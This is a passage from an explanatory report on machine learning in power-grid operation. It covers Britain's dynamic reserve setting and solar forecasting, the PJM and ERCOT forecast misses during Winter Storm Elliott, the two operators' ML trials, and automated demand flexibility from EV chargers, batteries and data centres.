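and that holds when the chance of being short is 0.3%. To accept a 1% risk instead, an engineer trains the model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

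The prototype had few large errors to learn from. Its records cover about 65,700 half-hours, and Evans and colleagues used three quarters of the days for training. Only about 150 of the training half-hours can lie above the 99.7% level, and many of those will have come one after another in the same storm.

Evans and colleagues also tried neural networks, which Hydro-Québec chose for its load forecast. The trees had a lower penalty four hours ahead (10.7 against 12.1), while the neural network had a slightly lower one at 24 hours (19.7 against 20.2). The team kept the trees, which took far less computing power to train.

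### A reason for every recommendation

Under the older method, staff assigned reserve to "pots", such as wind or solar, so they could explain a figure of 3,500 MW by showing how much was in each pot. The machine learning model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so its total has no such breakdown. National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) lists an explanation for every recommendation as a key requirement from the control room.

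Evans and colleagues say that control engineers need to see what led to a figure before they will trust it enough to use it. An engineer who knows that the wind forecast has just changed can also use this information to see how much of the recommended reserve depended on that forecast.

The project used a method named SHAP, which comes from game theory. It starts from a baseline, roughly the model's average output, and divides the difference between the baseline and today's figure among the inputs. Because the inputs interact, the effect of one depends on which others the model already has, so SHAP averages over every order in which they could arrive. Take an invented model with only two inputs, wind and time of day:

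| What the model knows | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Neither input | 3,500 MW |
| Wind only | 3,800 MW |
| Time of day only | 3,450 MW |
| Both | 3,900 MW |

Wind adds 300 MW if it comes first and 450 MW if it comes after time of day, so its contribution is the average, 375 MW. Time of day subtracts 50 MW if it comes first and adds 100 MW if it comes after wind, which averages 25 MW. The two contributions add up to the full 400 MW.

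For the half-hour from 18:30 on 2 June 2021, the prototype's baseline was 3,553 MW. The output of small wind farms, at 30% of capacity, added 473 MW, the expected change in wind speed added 93 MW, and differences in wind speed across the country added 89 MW. Time of day subtracted 114 MW and the other five inputs together subtracted about 99 MW, bringing the recommendation to 3,995 MW.

The recommended reserve can fall as wind rises. In ESO's example of a spring day, the recommendation at noon was about 350 MW above the baseline because wind was weak and solar output was near its peak, when solar forecast errors can be largest. By 19:30, the wind had risen to a level at which it varied less and solar no longer added error, so the recommendation was about 650 MW below the baseline. At noon on a stormy day with gusts and thick cloud, the recommendation was about 700 MW above the baseline.

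Kalair (2024), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, a later evaluation for the Smith Institute, warns that engineers cannot use these breakdowns to isolate the influence of a single input, because the inputs carry overlapping information. Time of day, season and air temperature all partly indicate how much sun there is, so solar panels may matter a lot even when the contribution labelled "solar" is small. The contributions also add up exactly to the model's total even when that total is wrong. If the model has underestimated the risk of a windy evening, for example, the engineer will see a complete breakdown of a figure that is too low.

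### Changing the figure and seeing the risk

The project's dashboard shows the recommended reserve for each half-hour together with its SHAP breakdown. Engineers can select a model, a time horizon and the percentage of shortfalls they are willing to accept. The Smith Institute's *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency*, written by the developers, also describes a control that lets users change the amount of reserve and see how the risk changes.

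The invented example shows why that is useful. Suppose an engineer wants to hold 250 MW less than recommended. On the windy day, cutting the reserve from 2,750 to 2,500 MW raises the risk of a shortfall from 0.3% to 0.6%. On the calm day, cutting it from 1,650 to 1,400 MW raises the risk to 1.0%. The same cut is more dangerous on the calm day because it is a larger share of the reserve, and few people would guess that without seeing the two percentages.

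The developers found it hard to learn what the control engineers wanted. The developers worked office hours, while the engineers worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings. Eventually, an engineer seconded to the office worked one control-room shift a week and carried questions and complaints back and forth. Engineers disagreed about how the dashboard should look, so the developers built in many display options. National Grid ESO reports that the engineers received the SHAP explanations well.

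### How much reserve the tests saved

Evans and colleagues compared the prototype's recommendations four hours ahead with those of the older method. The average positive reserve was almost the same, at 3,546 MW for the prototype and 3,536 MW for the older method. The prototype's reserve fell short in 0.43% of half-hours and the older method's in 2.66%, which over a full year would be about 75 half-hours against 466. The prototype's shortfalls were also smaller, averaging 397 MW against 744 MW, with a maximum of 1,490 MW against 4,406 MW.

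This looks like the invented example, in which the grid operator takes the whole benefit as lower risk. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the prototype in two ways. They changed the definition of the error, so the two methods had different targets. They also picked the test days at random from the whole period, so the prototype could be trained on a Monday and a Wednesday and then tested on the Tuesday between them, while the older method used only past data. Even with these advantages, the prototype's 0.43% is above the 0.3% it was meant to achieve.

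A fairer test trains a model only on earlier data and checks it on later data, as a control room would use it. Kalair ran such tests in 2024 and measured how many megawatts of reserve a dynamic model saved compared with an equivalent static model. When run six hours ahead, the dynamic model saved an average of 266 MW of positive reserve and fell short in 0.6% of half-hours, against a target of 0.3%. The model that runs at 11:00 for the next day saved 541 MW and fell short in 1.1%, against the same target.

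So the model with the largest saving missed its risk target by the most, and some of that saving probably came from holding too little backup power. On the windy day in the invented example, letting the risk rise from 0.3% to 1.1% would free about 460 MW without any improvement in the method. How much of the 541 MW is a real gain depends on how often the static model's reserve fell short over the same period.

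The published figures for positive reserve therefore measure different things:

| Source | Reserve, compared with a fixed method | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evans and colleagues | 10 MW more, with far fewer shortfalls | Past data, test days picked at random |
| National Grid ESO | 380 MW less | Model's recommendations, before use in the control room |
| Kalair, six hours ahead | 266 MW less | Past data, trained only on earlier periods, 0.6% shortfalls |
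| Kalair, next day | 541 MW less | The same, 1.1% shortfalls |
| Smith Institute | Over 300 MW less | Projection for when the tool goes live |

The developers' figure of over 300 MW "each settlement period" (half-hour) means that the reserve level is lower by that amount throughout the day, so the figure should not be summed over the 48 half-hours. They suggest that this could be worth millions of pounds a week when energy prices are high. Holding 300 MW less for the 168 hours of a week reduces reserve by 50,400 MW-hours, so saving £2 million would require a price of about £40 per megawatt per hour.

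### From prototype to daily auction

It is harder to establish whether the control room relies on the tool now. In July 2023, National Grid ESO planned to run it in shadow mode, where staff would see its recommendations but still use the older method to decide how much backup power to hold. By February 2024 the models were on ESO's own computers, and ESO announced that it would use them to help decide how much backup power to buy through a new service named Balancing Reserve.

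Under this service, power plants and batteries offer capacity for each half-hour of the next day, and an auction picks the winners. When the auctions began in March 2024, the target was a flat 400 MW in each direction. ESO planned to move to a higher target that followed a fixed daily pattern, and only later to a fully dynamic one. It gave the model's range as 400 to 4,000 MW, so the first target was at the bottom of that range.

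National Grid ESO also publishes a forecast of how much Balancing Reserve it will need, the *Balancing Reserve Auction Requirement Forecast*. It contains an approximate medium-term figure, made without detailed wind and solar forecasts, and a daily figure that adds the latest short-term data. In 2023 the Dynamic Reserve Setting project had trained a similar pair of models, one to forecast five days ahead using only calendar data and the time of day, and another to run at 06:00 for the auction. The published figures therefore probably come from that project, although the dataset's description does not name it.

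NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2025) comes closest to confirming that the national model is in live use. NESO writes there that the model "has delivered savings of hundreds of megawatts" per half-hour compared with the previous method. It gives no calculation, and elsewhere in the document it describes up to 300 MW as an early estimate of what the model could save. The Smith Institute still calls NESO's current approach static on its web page. The model most likely informs the daily auction, but its role in the rest of NESO's reserve is unconfirmed. There is no published measurement of savings in live operation to compare with the back-tests.

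According to NESO's *Balancing Reserve Guidance Document* (2025), control engineers dispatch the reserve manually, for instance when wind output stays below forecast, and units have up to ten minutes to respond. Dynamic Reserve Setting is therefore an advisory system. Its advice matters most the day before, when the auction settles how much reserve the engineers will have available.

Belgium's grid operator, Elia, has gone further and has used machine learning since 2020 to decide each day how much reserve to hold the next day. Its software finds past periods in which conditions such as forecast load, wind and solar output were similar to the next day's, and estimates the next day's risk from the errors in those periods. It then adds the risk that a power plant or cable fails. European rules require such reserve to cover at least 99% of imbalances. In the invented example, covering 99% on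 the windy day would take about 2,330 MW, some 420 MW less than covering 99.7%. A shortfall is also less dangerous in Belgium, because its generators turn in step with those of most of continental Europe, while Britain has to keep its frequency stable on its own.

### Reserve in the right place

A national total doesn't show where the reserve is. If the lines from Scotland to England are already full, 500 MW of spare capacity in Scotland can't help when demand in London runs above the forecast, and NESO would have paid for reserve it couldn't use.

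In September 2024, NESO and the Smith Institute began work on models that recommend reserve region by region. NESO hopes to buy less reserve that can't be delivered because a transmission line is full, to lose less power in transmission and to let a surplus in one region offset a deficit in a neighbouring one. By June 2025 they had matched the data to regions, chosen the first inputs and begun adapting the training. National inputs remained important in every region, supplemented by local demand forecasts, small wind farms and air temperature. The project's entry on the Energy Networks Association's innovation portal describes the same stage, with training and a map-based dashboard still to come.

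Independent regional errors partly cancel in a national total, as with Québec's substations, and regional models lose that advantage. If four regions had independent errors with a spread of 500 MW each, the national spread would be 1,000 MW. At 2.75 times the spread, NESO would hold 2,750 MW of reserve for the country as a whole, but 5,500 MW if it held reserve for each region separately. It can avoid most of that increase only if the regions can share reserve, which again depends on the lines between them.

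### Quartz Solar: forecasting the sun over Britain

Much of Britain's solar capacity is on roofs and small solar farms that the control room doesn't meter. When the sun comes out, engineers see only a fall in demand on the national grid. An error in the solar forecast therefore looks like an error in the demand forecast. This matters because the accuracy of NESO's demand forecasts has been below standard, as NESO admits in its *End-Scheme Incentives Report* (2025).

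NESO's control room has had Quartz Solar since 2025. Its developer is Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company that applies machine learning to energy forecasting. The main model, PVNet, is a neural network that combines several kinds of data:

1. **Satellite images.** One part of the network takes a series of recent images and reduces them to a list of numbers that reflect where the clouds are and how they are moving.
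2. **Weather forecasts.** Another part does the same with maps of forecast cloud, sunlight and temperature.
3. **Past output.** The network also receives recent estimates of solar output in each area, and the position of the sun.

The last layers combine all of this into a forecast of solar output for the coming half-hours.

Satellite images help most with forecasts for the next few hours. If a bank of cloud is 60 km west of a group of solar farms and moving towards them at 30 km an hour, it will arrive in about two hours, and recent images show this more precisely than a weather forecast from that morning. By the next day the cloud will have changed shape or gone, so a solar forecast for that day has to rely mostly on the weather forecast. Kalair describes the forecasts that Open Climate Fix supplied as a blend of PVNet and a gradient-boosted tree model, with the mix depending on how far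 ahead the forecast is. They include a probabilistic forecast as well as a single best estimate.

Testing such a forecast requires the true output, which can only be estimated because most roofs have no meters. The usual estimate is PV Live, and Kalair notes that it may contain errors too.

Kalair tested how much the forecasts helped Dynamic Reserve Setting. Replacing the grid operator's national solar forecasts with Open Climate Fix's single best estimates did not improve any of the models for positive reserve. The model that recommends negative reserve at 08:00 for the next day benefited most. When Kalair added the probabilistic forecasts, the six-hour and 11:00 models for positive reserve saved more megawatts, with only a small rise in risk. This makes sense because reserve covers uncertainty. A forecast of "3,000 MW, give or take 200" calls for less reserve than "3,000 MW, give or take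 900", but the single best estimate is 3,000 MW in both cases.

Kalair also ran the models with PV Live's estimates of actual solar output in place of a forecast. In the six-hour model, this raised the saving by about 64 MW, from 266 to 330 MW, while shortfalls rose from 0.6% to 0.7% of half-hours. Wind has a larger effect in these models, and Kalair suggests that better wind forecasts could improve them considerably.

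That result helps in judging the most quoted estimate of Quartz Solar's value, £30 million a year. The figure has to be calculated because nobody can observe what NESO would have spent on the same days with its old forecast. At an assumed price of £10 for each megawatt held for an hour, 64 MW of reserve costs about £5.6 million a year. The price would have to be about £53 for the reserve alone to be worth £30 million. If the estimate is right, most of the savings probably come from other decisions, such as no longer starting gas plants for a cloudy afternoon that turns out sunny.

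## PJM and ERCOT: a missed forecast and cautious adoption

PJM runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and ERCOT runs the grid that carries about 90% of the load in Texas. Both underestimated demand by thousands of megawatts when Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold just before Christmas 2022. Both have since published accounts of where they use machine learning and what limits that use.

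### Two days in December 2022

*Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes PJM's forecasting method. Three companies supplied weather forecasts for 28 weather stations. Several models, each trained on three years of records, turned these into load forecasts, which software combined in a weighted average that it updated every hour. For the next-day forecast, support staff adjusted the result by hand, using what they knew of each model's weaknesses, and agreed on a final figure with the operators.

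On 22 December, PJM raised its peak forecast for the next day from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, but the increase was much too small.

| | 23 December | 24 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast peak | 126,968 MW | 121,723 MW |
| Actual peak | 136,010 MW | 131,113 MW |
| Shortfall in the forecast | 9,042 MW | 9,390 MW |
| Shortfall as a share of actual load | 6.6% | 7.2% |

For 24 December, human judgment probably made the forecast worse. The preliminary forecast was 124,000 MW. When staff were finalising it on the 23rd, load was below that day's forecast, and they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to. Then the cold air spread across the region, and load climbed all day.

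The forecast improved as the hours passed. According to Sotkiewicz, the forecast for 08:00 on the 24th was 8.6% too low at 05:45 on the 23rd and 3.7% too low by 23:45 that night. But by then it was too late to start the slowest plants.

None of this stands out in the monthly average. PJM's *System Operations Report* for December 2022 gives a mean error of 2.20% for the daily peaks. Alison Silverstein, a consultant formerly at the federal energy regulator, FERC, told S&P Global (2023) that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

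### Why three years of records were not enough

PJM's training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and contained no cold as severe as Elliott's. In some areas the temperature fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours, S&P Global reports, breaking the PJM record of 22 °F (12 °C) set in 2014. The data also contained no Christmas Eve that fell on a Saturday, which had last happened in 2016.

Holidays normally lower demand because offices and schools close. PJM's holiday forecasts had tended to be too high in earlier years, so staff had changed their methods to produce lower ones. During Winter Storm Elliott, that correction lowered the forecast when it should have been raised.

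FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) points to electric heating as another cause. A heat pump draws warmth from the outside air, and in severe cold it needs help from a resistance heater, which uses far more power. Hourly demand at −10 °F (−23 °C) can be up to four times what it is at freezing. Heaters in different houses normally switch on and off at different times, but after a very fast drop in temperature they all run constantly, so load rises more than on an ordinary cold day.

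The inquiry examined 64 peak forecasts that eight grid operators made between one and four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December. Some operators later reran their models with the actual temperatures and the forecasts were still wrong, so even perfect weather forecasts would not have eliminated the errors. PJM, by contrast, attributed its large misses of July 2026 to the weather. Two utilities that had added a margin for forecast error had the smallest errors on 24 December.

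New England's grid operator forecast its peak well. It told S&P Global that its customers depend less on electric heating and that temperatures there may have been closer to normal, which fits the explanation.

ERCOT's miss also had more mundane causes, which extra training data would not have fixed. It forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for 22 December, but the actual peak was 73,658 MW. An upgrade to its main forecasting software, which went live on 6 December, had led to forecasts that subtracted the holiday effect twice. ERCOT noticed this in the days before the storm. The software's maker, Itron, denies that its product was at fault and says ERCOT switched to other forecasts because it had not had time to test the new features. ERCOT's backup system could use only one company's weather forecast, which made its errors larger.

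### The power plants did more harm than the forecast

PJM expected to have about 155,700 MW of generating capacity on 24 December, about 34,000 MW more than its load forecast. If every plant had run as its owner had declared, the forecast error would have reduced this margin by 9,390 MW, to about 24,600 MW.

About 47,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable for the morning peak, five times the error in the load forecast. Gas plants accounted for roughly 70% of the failures. Equipment froze or broke down, and some plants could not get fuel. In 92% of cases, the owner gave PJM less than an hour's warning or reported the failure after it had happened. PJM's forecast of plant failures was arguably its worst that week. Based on recent cold spells, it expected 5% to 10% of generation to fail, but 24% did.

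The two errors also made each other worse. On the evening of the 23rd, about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants could no longer start in time to help. Operators might have started some of them earlier if the load forecast had been higher.

Operators made up the difference manually. From about 16:00 on the 23rd they cut exports to neighbouring grids. They borrowed up to 1,500 MW from the grids to the northeast, ordered plants to run above their normal maximum and called on customers who had agreed to cut their use in an emergency. PJM expected those customers to cut 4,336 MW, but they cut only about 1,100 MW. Shortly before midnight it asked the public to save power.

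PJM's staff also considered an emergency order that would have started every available resource at once. They decided against it because it could have overloaded power lines and would have drained the reservoirs of the pumped-storage plants, whose water they were rationing through the day. A better load forecast would have given them more time, but they would still have had to make that choice.

PJM did not have to cut off any customers, but utilities in the Southeast cut more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, at different times. FERC and NERC call this the largest controlled power cut ever recorded on the eastern grid.

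### Training on days that never happened

One proposed remedy is to add artificial extreme days to the training data. Engineers take a real January day, lower its temperatures by, say, 10 °C, strengthen the wind, and calculate how much power people would have used. They then train the model on both the real and artificial days, so that it has examples of conditions missing from the records.

The difficulty is that an artificial day, unlike a real one, has no meter reading, so somebody has to work out its load. Suppose the coldest day in the records was −10 °C, with a load of 125,000 MW, and load had been rising by 1,000 MW for each degree of cooling. Below −10 °C, backup heaters raise this rate to 1,500 MW per degree. If tomorrow is −16 °C, the true load will be 134,000 MW.

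| Model | Forecast for −16 °C |
| --- | --- |
| Decision trees trained on real days | 125,000 MW |
| Straight line fitted to real days | 131,000 MW |
| Model trained on artificial days that allow for backup heaters | 134,000 MW |

The decision trees put −16 °C in the same group as the coldest day they were fitted to, so they predict that day's load. The straight line does better but doesn't account for the heaters. If the engineers had extended that line to make their artificial days, the model would have learned to forecast 131,000 MW, and the training results would not have revealed the mistake. Artificial days can include only what the people who make them already know. Before Elliott, most of the grid operators in the federal inquiry expected a holiday to lower demand even in extreme cold, so any artificial storms they made would probably have included that error.

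The number of such days also matters. If engineers add 50 artificial storm days to three years of data, or about 1,096 days, a model might start to forecast too much load on ordinary cold days, and PJM would pay for plants it didn't need. For a fair test, engineers would create the artificial days without any data from Elliott, then check the model on both Elliott and a normal winter.

PJM's own changes relied on real data. *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) reports that PJM now runs its planning department's model, which uses a longer history of data and a different method, alongside its operations model. PJM also extended its weather forecasts from seven days to 15, strengthened its forecasting staff and set up a process for adjusting the forecast when extreme weather makes a large error likely. It revised its conditions for holding more reserve as well. The longer history contains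 more cold days, but the older ones date from when there were fewer heat pumps and data centres.

FERC and NERC staff suggested planning several days ahead for a wider range of outcomes in load, plant failures, fuel and the needs of neighbouring grids. This would cover the failures that did the most damage in 2022.

### The winters of 2025 and 2026

It is hard to tell whether PJM has become better at forecasting extreme cold. Enverus, a company that sells competing forecasts, reports that on Friday 12 December 2025 PJM forecast a peak of about 126,000 MW for the following Monday. Load that day exceeded 135,000 MW. That error is about as large as those during Elliott, but PJM made the forecast three days ahead and still had time to correct it. Enverus also chose an example in which its own forecast, 133,000 MW, was much closer.

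Six weeks later PJM seems to have made the opposite error and forecast too much demand. Reuters' *Largest US Electric Grid Expects All-Time Record Winter Demand* (2026) reported a forecast of 144,465 MW for 27 January, which would have beaten the winter record of 143,700 MW set a year earlier. Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026), an account of PJM's review of that month, lists 29 and 30 January, but not the 27th, as new entries among the ten highest winter peaks. The weather was warmer than expected, and closed schools and offices reduced demand.

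Closures lowered load in January 2026. PJM's staff had expected the same effect during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, but they were wrong. A model that had learned from Elliott to ignore closures in cold weather would have made the January forecast even higher. Two examples are too few to show a trend, and neither is a next-day forecast.

### What PJM tried and what it dropped

PJM had been experimenting with machine learning since 2019, when it set up a team of volunteers from across the company. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes six projects.

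| Task | Result of the trial | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast power flows to and from neighbouring grids | Very accurate at some borders | PJM stopped, as nobody could maintain the model |
| Flag odd bids in a financial market | Found outliers, but not whether they were harmful | PJM had no procedure for acting on them |
| Flag odd changes in local load | Showed a storm crossing the region | PJM stopped, as operators could not act on it |
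| Find the outage tickets that involve new equipment | Worked, but only after a lot of text preparation | PJM left the task to people |
| Choose which local lines to cut off in an emergency | Passed its tests | An operator would still have to check each plan |
| Answer staff questions about PJM's manuals | Imperfect but useful | PJM saw potential to save staff time |

Projects seldom stopped because of poor accuracy. PJM had planned to use the model for flows between grids, which was built with XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees. These flows matter greatly in an emergency. During Elliott, PJM went from exporting almost 11,000 MW to importing about 2,800 MW in less than a day. But much of that swing came from operators cutting trades, and a model trained on normal trading would probably not have predicted it.

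A high accuracy score can be misleading for the outage tickets because few of them involve new equipment. If two in every hundred do, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time but finds none of those tickets. Walter and colleagues also worried about bias, because each company writes its tickets differently and the text needed different preparation.

A violent windstorm in 2022 prompted the project on cutting off customers. PJM had to order a utility to disconnect some customers before failures could spread. Its tools are designed for one overloaded line and one possible failure at a time, but that day 16 lines were out of service and there were ten possible failures to consider. The new method calculates the smallest cut that would relieve all the overloads together, then uses machine learning to group local lines into alternative ways of making that cut.

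Walter and colleagues draw four lessons from these projects. Volunteers can make only limited progress with machine learning because their regular jobs come first. A team should know at the start what it will do with the results. Human judgment remains necessary, especially in an emergency that the training data doesn't cover. Small tools that save staff time are a good place to begin.

They also list five things an organisation needs first: skilled staff, a clear purpose, good data, continuing maintenance and security. Their example for maintenance is the pandemic. Between March and May 2020, PJM's weekday peak load fell by 10.4% on average, so models trained on earlier years no longer matched demand. Somebody has to notice the change and decide whether to retrain the model or fall back on another. Security means protecting the training data from tampering and confidential information about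 the grid from theft.

### What ERCOT uses

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use. One forecasts how much energy is left in the batteries on the Texas grid. A 100 MW battery with 50 MWh of charge can run at full power for only half an hour, so an operator who knows only its power rating may count on it for too long. The other forecasts demand from large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their use quickly.

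Both make predictions two hours, a day and a week ahead. The software averages the forecasts of seven models, most of them built from decision trees, and retrains the models every morning on the last 240 hours of data. That lets them keep up with a fast-changing fleet of batteries, but when a storm arrives, the last ten days of records may contain no cold weather. For some extreme conditions, ERCOT adds a forecast from a neural network.

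ERCOT gives these average errors for a typical week:

| | Whole week | Three morning hours | Three evening hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery charge | 619 MWh (6.2%) | 631 MWh (6.4%) | 429 MWh (4.3%) |
| Large flexible loads | 185 MW (6.6%) | 135 MW (4.8%) | 449 MW (16.0%) |

The flexible loads are hardest to predict in the evening, perhaps because high prices lead some of them to switch off then. In all three periods, dividing the error in megawatts by the percentage error gives about 2,800 MW. ERCOT therefore seems to have calculated the percentages by dividing by a fixed amount, as solar forecasters often do, so they are not comparable with those for ordinary load. An error of 449 MW is small for the whole grid, well under a tenth of ERCOT's forecast error on 22 December 2022.

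ERCOT also lists a tool for detecting odd market prices among its current uses, but describes it as still in development. Most wrong prices come from faulty data fed into the dispatch software. Staff use fixed rules to look for these prices, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The tool combines statistical tests with machine learning. It examines the input data together with the price, because a price six standard deviations above average may be an error or may be correct on a freezing evening.

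### Uses under study, and what stands in the way

ERCOT's list of possible uses is much longer. Machine learning might predict which power plants will fail, how customers will respond to prices, or on which days the load forecast is likely to be badly wrong. It might also trace the source of unstable swings in power, or predict which planned plants developers will build. ERCOT also suggests that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could search its documents and recommend actions in an emergency, including cutting off customers. It calls its assessment of the main list preliminary.

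A model that forecasts plant failures would address the larger problem of December 2022, but it would be hard to train because the storms that cause mass failures are rare.

ERCOT treats its data as the top-priority barrier to adopting machine learning. Much of that data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across departments. Few of its staff have the training to build models, because it has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems. Security standards limit its use of cloud computing, and buying enough computers of its own would be expensive. Models need constant adjustment as the grid changes. Data that nobody considered sensitive may need protection once operators base decisions on it. ERCOT also says adoption has been slow partly because engineers find it hard to see how a model reached its result.

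PJM and ERCOT have adopted machine learning most where mistakes are noticed quickly and do limited damage. An operator can compare a battery forecast with the real charge an hour later, and an employee can check the manual page that a chatbot cites. PJM still has people confirm when new equipment goes live and decide when to cut off customers. These decisions are hard to reverse, and a mistake could endanger the grid or leave homes without heat.

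Planning falls between these extremes. ERCOT has been working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2026 on the studies that a grid operator needs before it connects a new user. Engineers simulate whether lines would overload or voltage would drop if a line or power plant failed while the new user was running. A large project can require thousands of simulations. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, which would take 500 hours to simulate at three minutes each. If a trained model could pick out the 500 most dangerous, simulating those would take 25 hours. Engineers could also simulate a random sample of the other 9,500 to estimate how many dangerous cases the model had missed.

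They can do this because the new user will not be connected for months, whereas a control room may have only minutes. The calculations take so long that ERCOT already limits the range of studies it runs in real time, so an operator would often have no full simulation to check a fast model's answer against.

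## Car chargers, batteries and data centres that software adjusts by itself

During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM called on customers who had agreed to cut their use in an emergency and got about a quarter of the 4,336 MW reduction it expected. Software can now make such cuts directly, by pausing a car charger, discharging a home battery or slowing a computing job. People decide beforehand which devices take part and set limits on what the software may do, but they don't approve each action.

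A virtual power plant is a group of thousands of such devices that software schedules together, so that a grid operator can use them somewhat like a single power station. Kraken (2025), a software company that grew out of the British supplier Octopus Energy, reported that its virtual power plant had more than 500,000 cars, batteries and heat pumps with a combined power of over 2,000 MW, or about 4 kW each. A grid operator can count on only part of that power, because at any time many cars are full, unplugged or away from home.

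### From the control room to a car and back

The British research project CrowdFlex tested each step of such a request. NESO's *CrowdFlex Report* (2025) covers 375 events between October 2024 and March 2025 in which NESO asked two companies to increase or reduce the charging of their customers' cars. About 14,000 customers were still taking part at the end.

If NESO wants less load between 18:00 and 19:00, it first needs a forecast of how many cars will be plugged in and how much of their charging can wait. NESO has had two models built to help its control room forecast and buy this flexibility. The request then goes to the companies that manage the chargers, which in this trial were the charger company Ohme and the energy supplier OVO.

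The company's software chooses which cars to pause. Each driver has set a battery level and a time by which the car must be ready, and the software has to meet both. If a car arrives at 18:00 and needs 21 kWh by 07:00, the software can pause it, because a 7 kW charger can deliver that in three hours, which leaves ten to spare. If the driver needs the same charge by 21:00, there is no time to spare, so the software does not pause the car.

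The chosen chargers receive a command over the internet, change their charging rate and report how much power they draw. A driver who needs the car sooner can override the plan. The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new home chargers to allow this.

The effect of the request is harder to measure because nobody can observe what the cars would have done without it, so CrowdFlex used control groups. When NESO asked for a reduction, OVO customers whom the trial paid for plugging in drew about 38% less than the control group, and Ohme's customers drew about 18% less. When NESO asked for more load, OVO customers on the more effective payment scheme drew an average of 0.91 kW, 52% more than the control group. That is a difference of about 0.31 kW per customer, so an extra 100 MW would require about 320,000 customers.

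Reductions were small during the evening peak, probably because customers were already avoiding charging then. A grid operator may therefore have little charging to cut when it most needs to.

Home batteries raise a similar measurement problem. California pays for battery discharge in hours when the day-ahead power price reaches $200 per MWh, a fixed rule that involves no learning. The California Energy Commission's *Staff Analysis of the DSGS Program 2024 Performance Data* (2025) found that participating households' batteries discharged 3.5 kW each in these hours. But on ordinary days the same batteries were already supplying their owners' homes at the same time of day, so only 2.1 kW was additional. Counting the whole discharge would have overstated the programme's effect by two thirds. The programme has since grown quickly, and its household batteries added 411 MW in July 2025. Latitude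 Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun's massive California VPP test* reports that in a two-hour test that month, a fleet led by the solar company Sunrun averaged 539 MW with nearly flat output.

### A charging tariff tested on 13,000 households

Some of the best published evidence on managed car charging comes from a tariff run by Octopus Energy, whose software charges cars when wholesale power is cheap, usually at night. For *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026) offered randomly chosen customers money to join, then compared electricity use over more than a year. Joining cut a household's use in peak hours by 42%. Middleton (2025) reports in *AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills* that the trial covered more than 13,000 households. Their use between 23:30 and 05:30 rose by half, their total use did not change, and they saved about £340 a year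 on average.

Drivers seldom intervened. The software scheduled 97.7% of the electricity, though this figure does not show how many charging sessions drivers overrode. More than half of the households never used the override, and 85% of those that switched to the tariff kept it for the full 12 months. Automation bias is less of a worry here than in a control room, because a driver finds out every morning whether the car is ready.

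The Centre for Net Zero, which Octopus founded, ran the trial, so it had some interest in a good result. Because the offers were random, the 42% is more credible than a comparison between customers who chose the tariff and those who didn't. But that figure describes the people who joined, and few may join elsewhere. EPIC (2026), an energy institute at the University of Chicago, describes an experiment that offered managed charging to a California utility's customers with electric cars. Enrolment was 1% with no payment, 2% with $5 and about 4% with $20. The programme had no measurable effect on electricity use. *If You Build It, They May Not Come*, the paper on that experiment, concludes that trials on volunteers have made managed charging look more effective than it is.

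The design of the two programmes may explain part of the difference. Californians who enrolled could turn on managed charging each time they plugged in, but rarely did. The British tariff manages every session unless the driver opts out.

### How a data centre slows its own work

Data centres that train and run AI models can draw hundreds of megawatts, and some of their work can be delayed. Training a model takes days or weeks, and the computers can save their progress, stop and resume later, but they have to answer users' questions promptly.

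Emerald AI, an American start-up, makes software named Conductor that uses this difference. Each job has a label showing how much it may slow down. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels, which allow a job's average speed to fall by 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours.

When a request arrives, Conductor can cap the power of the computer chips, pause jobs or give a job fewer chips. A simulator, trained on how each job's speed depends on its power, predicts the effects of different combinations of these actions. Conductor then chooses a combination that reaches the power target and keeps every job within its limit. It can put most of the cut on a few very flexible jobs or spread it over all jobs in proportion to their labels.

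The labels determine how much power the software can save. Colangelo and colleagues tested four mixes of jobs on 32 servers with eight chips each. If all servers draw the same power, and slowing a job saves power in proportion, the largest possible cut is

cut = (0.10 × n₁ + 0.25 × n₂ + 0.50 × n₃) / 32

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of servers whose jobs may slow by 10%, 25% and 50%. "Inference" in the table means running a finished model.

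| Mix of jobs | Servers at 0% | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | Largest cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% training, 20% inference | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 36% |
| Half inference, all of it urgent | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 25% |
| Half inference, all of it flexible | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

The real limits are looser than these. Capping a chip's power often slows it only slightly, and a job that may slow by half on average over six hours could stop completely for three of them. But the two mixes with equal shares of inference differ by ten percentage points, mostly because of the labels. In the trial, the researchers chose the labels with advice from industry. A paying customer might mark every job urgent unless flexible jobs cost less.

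### Phoenix and London

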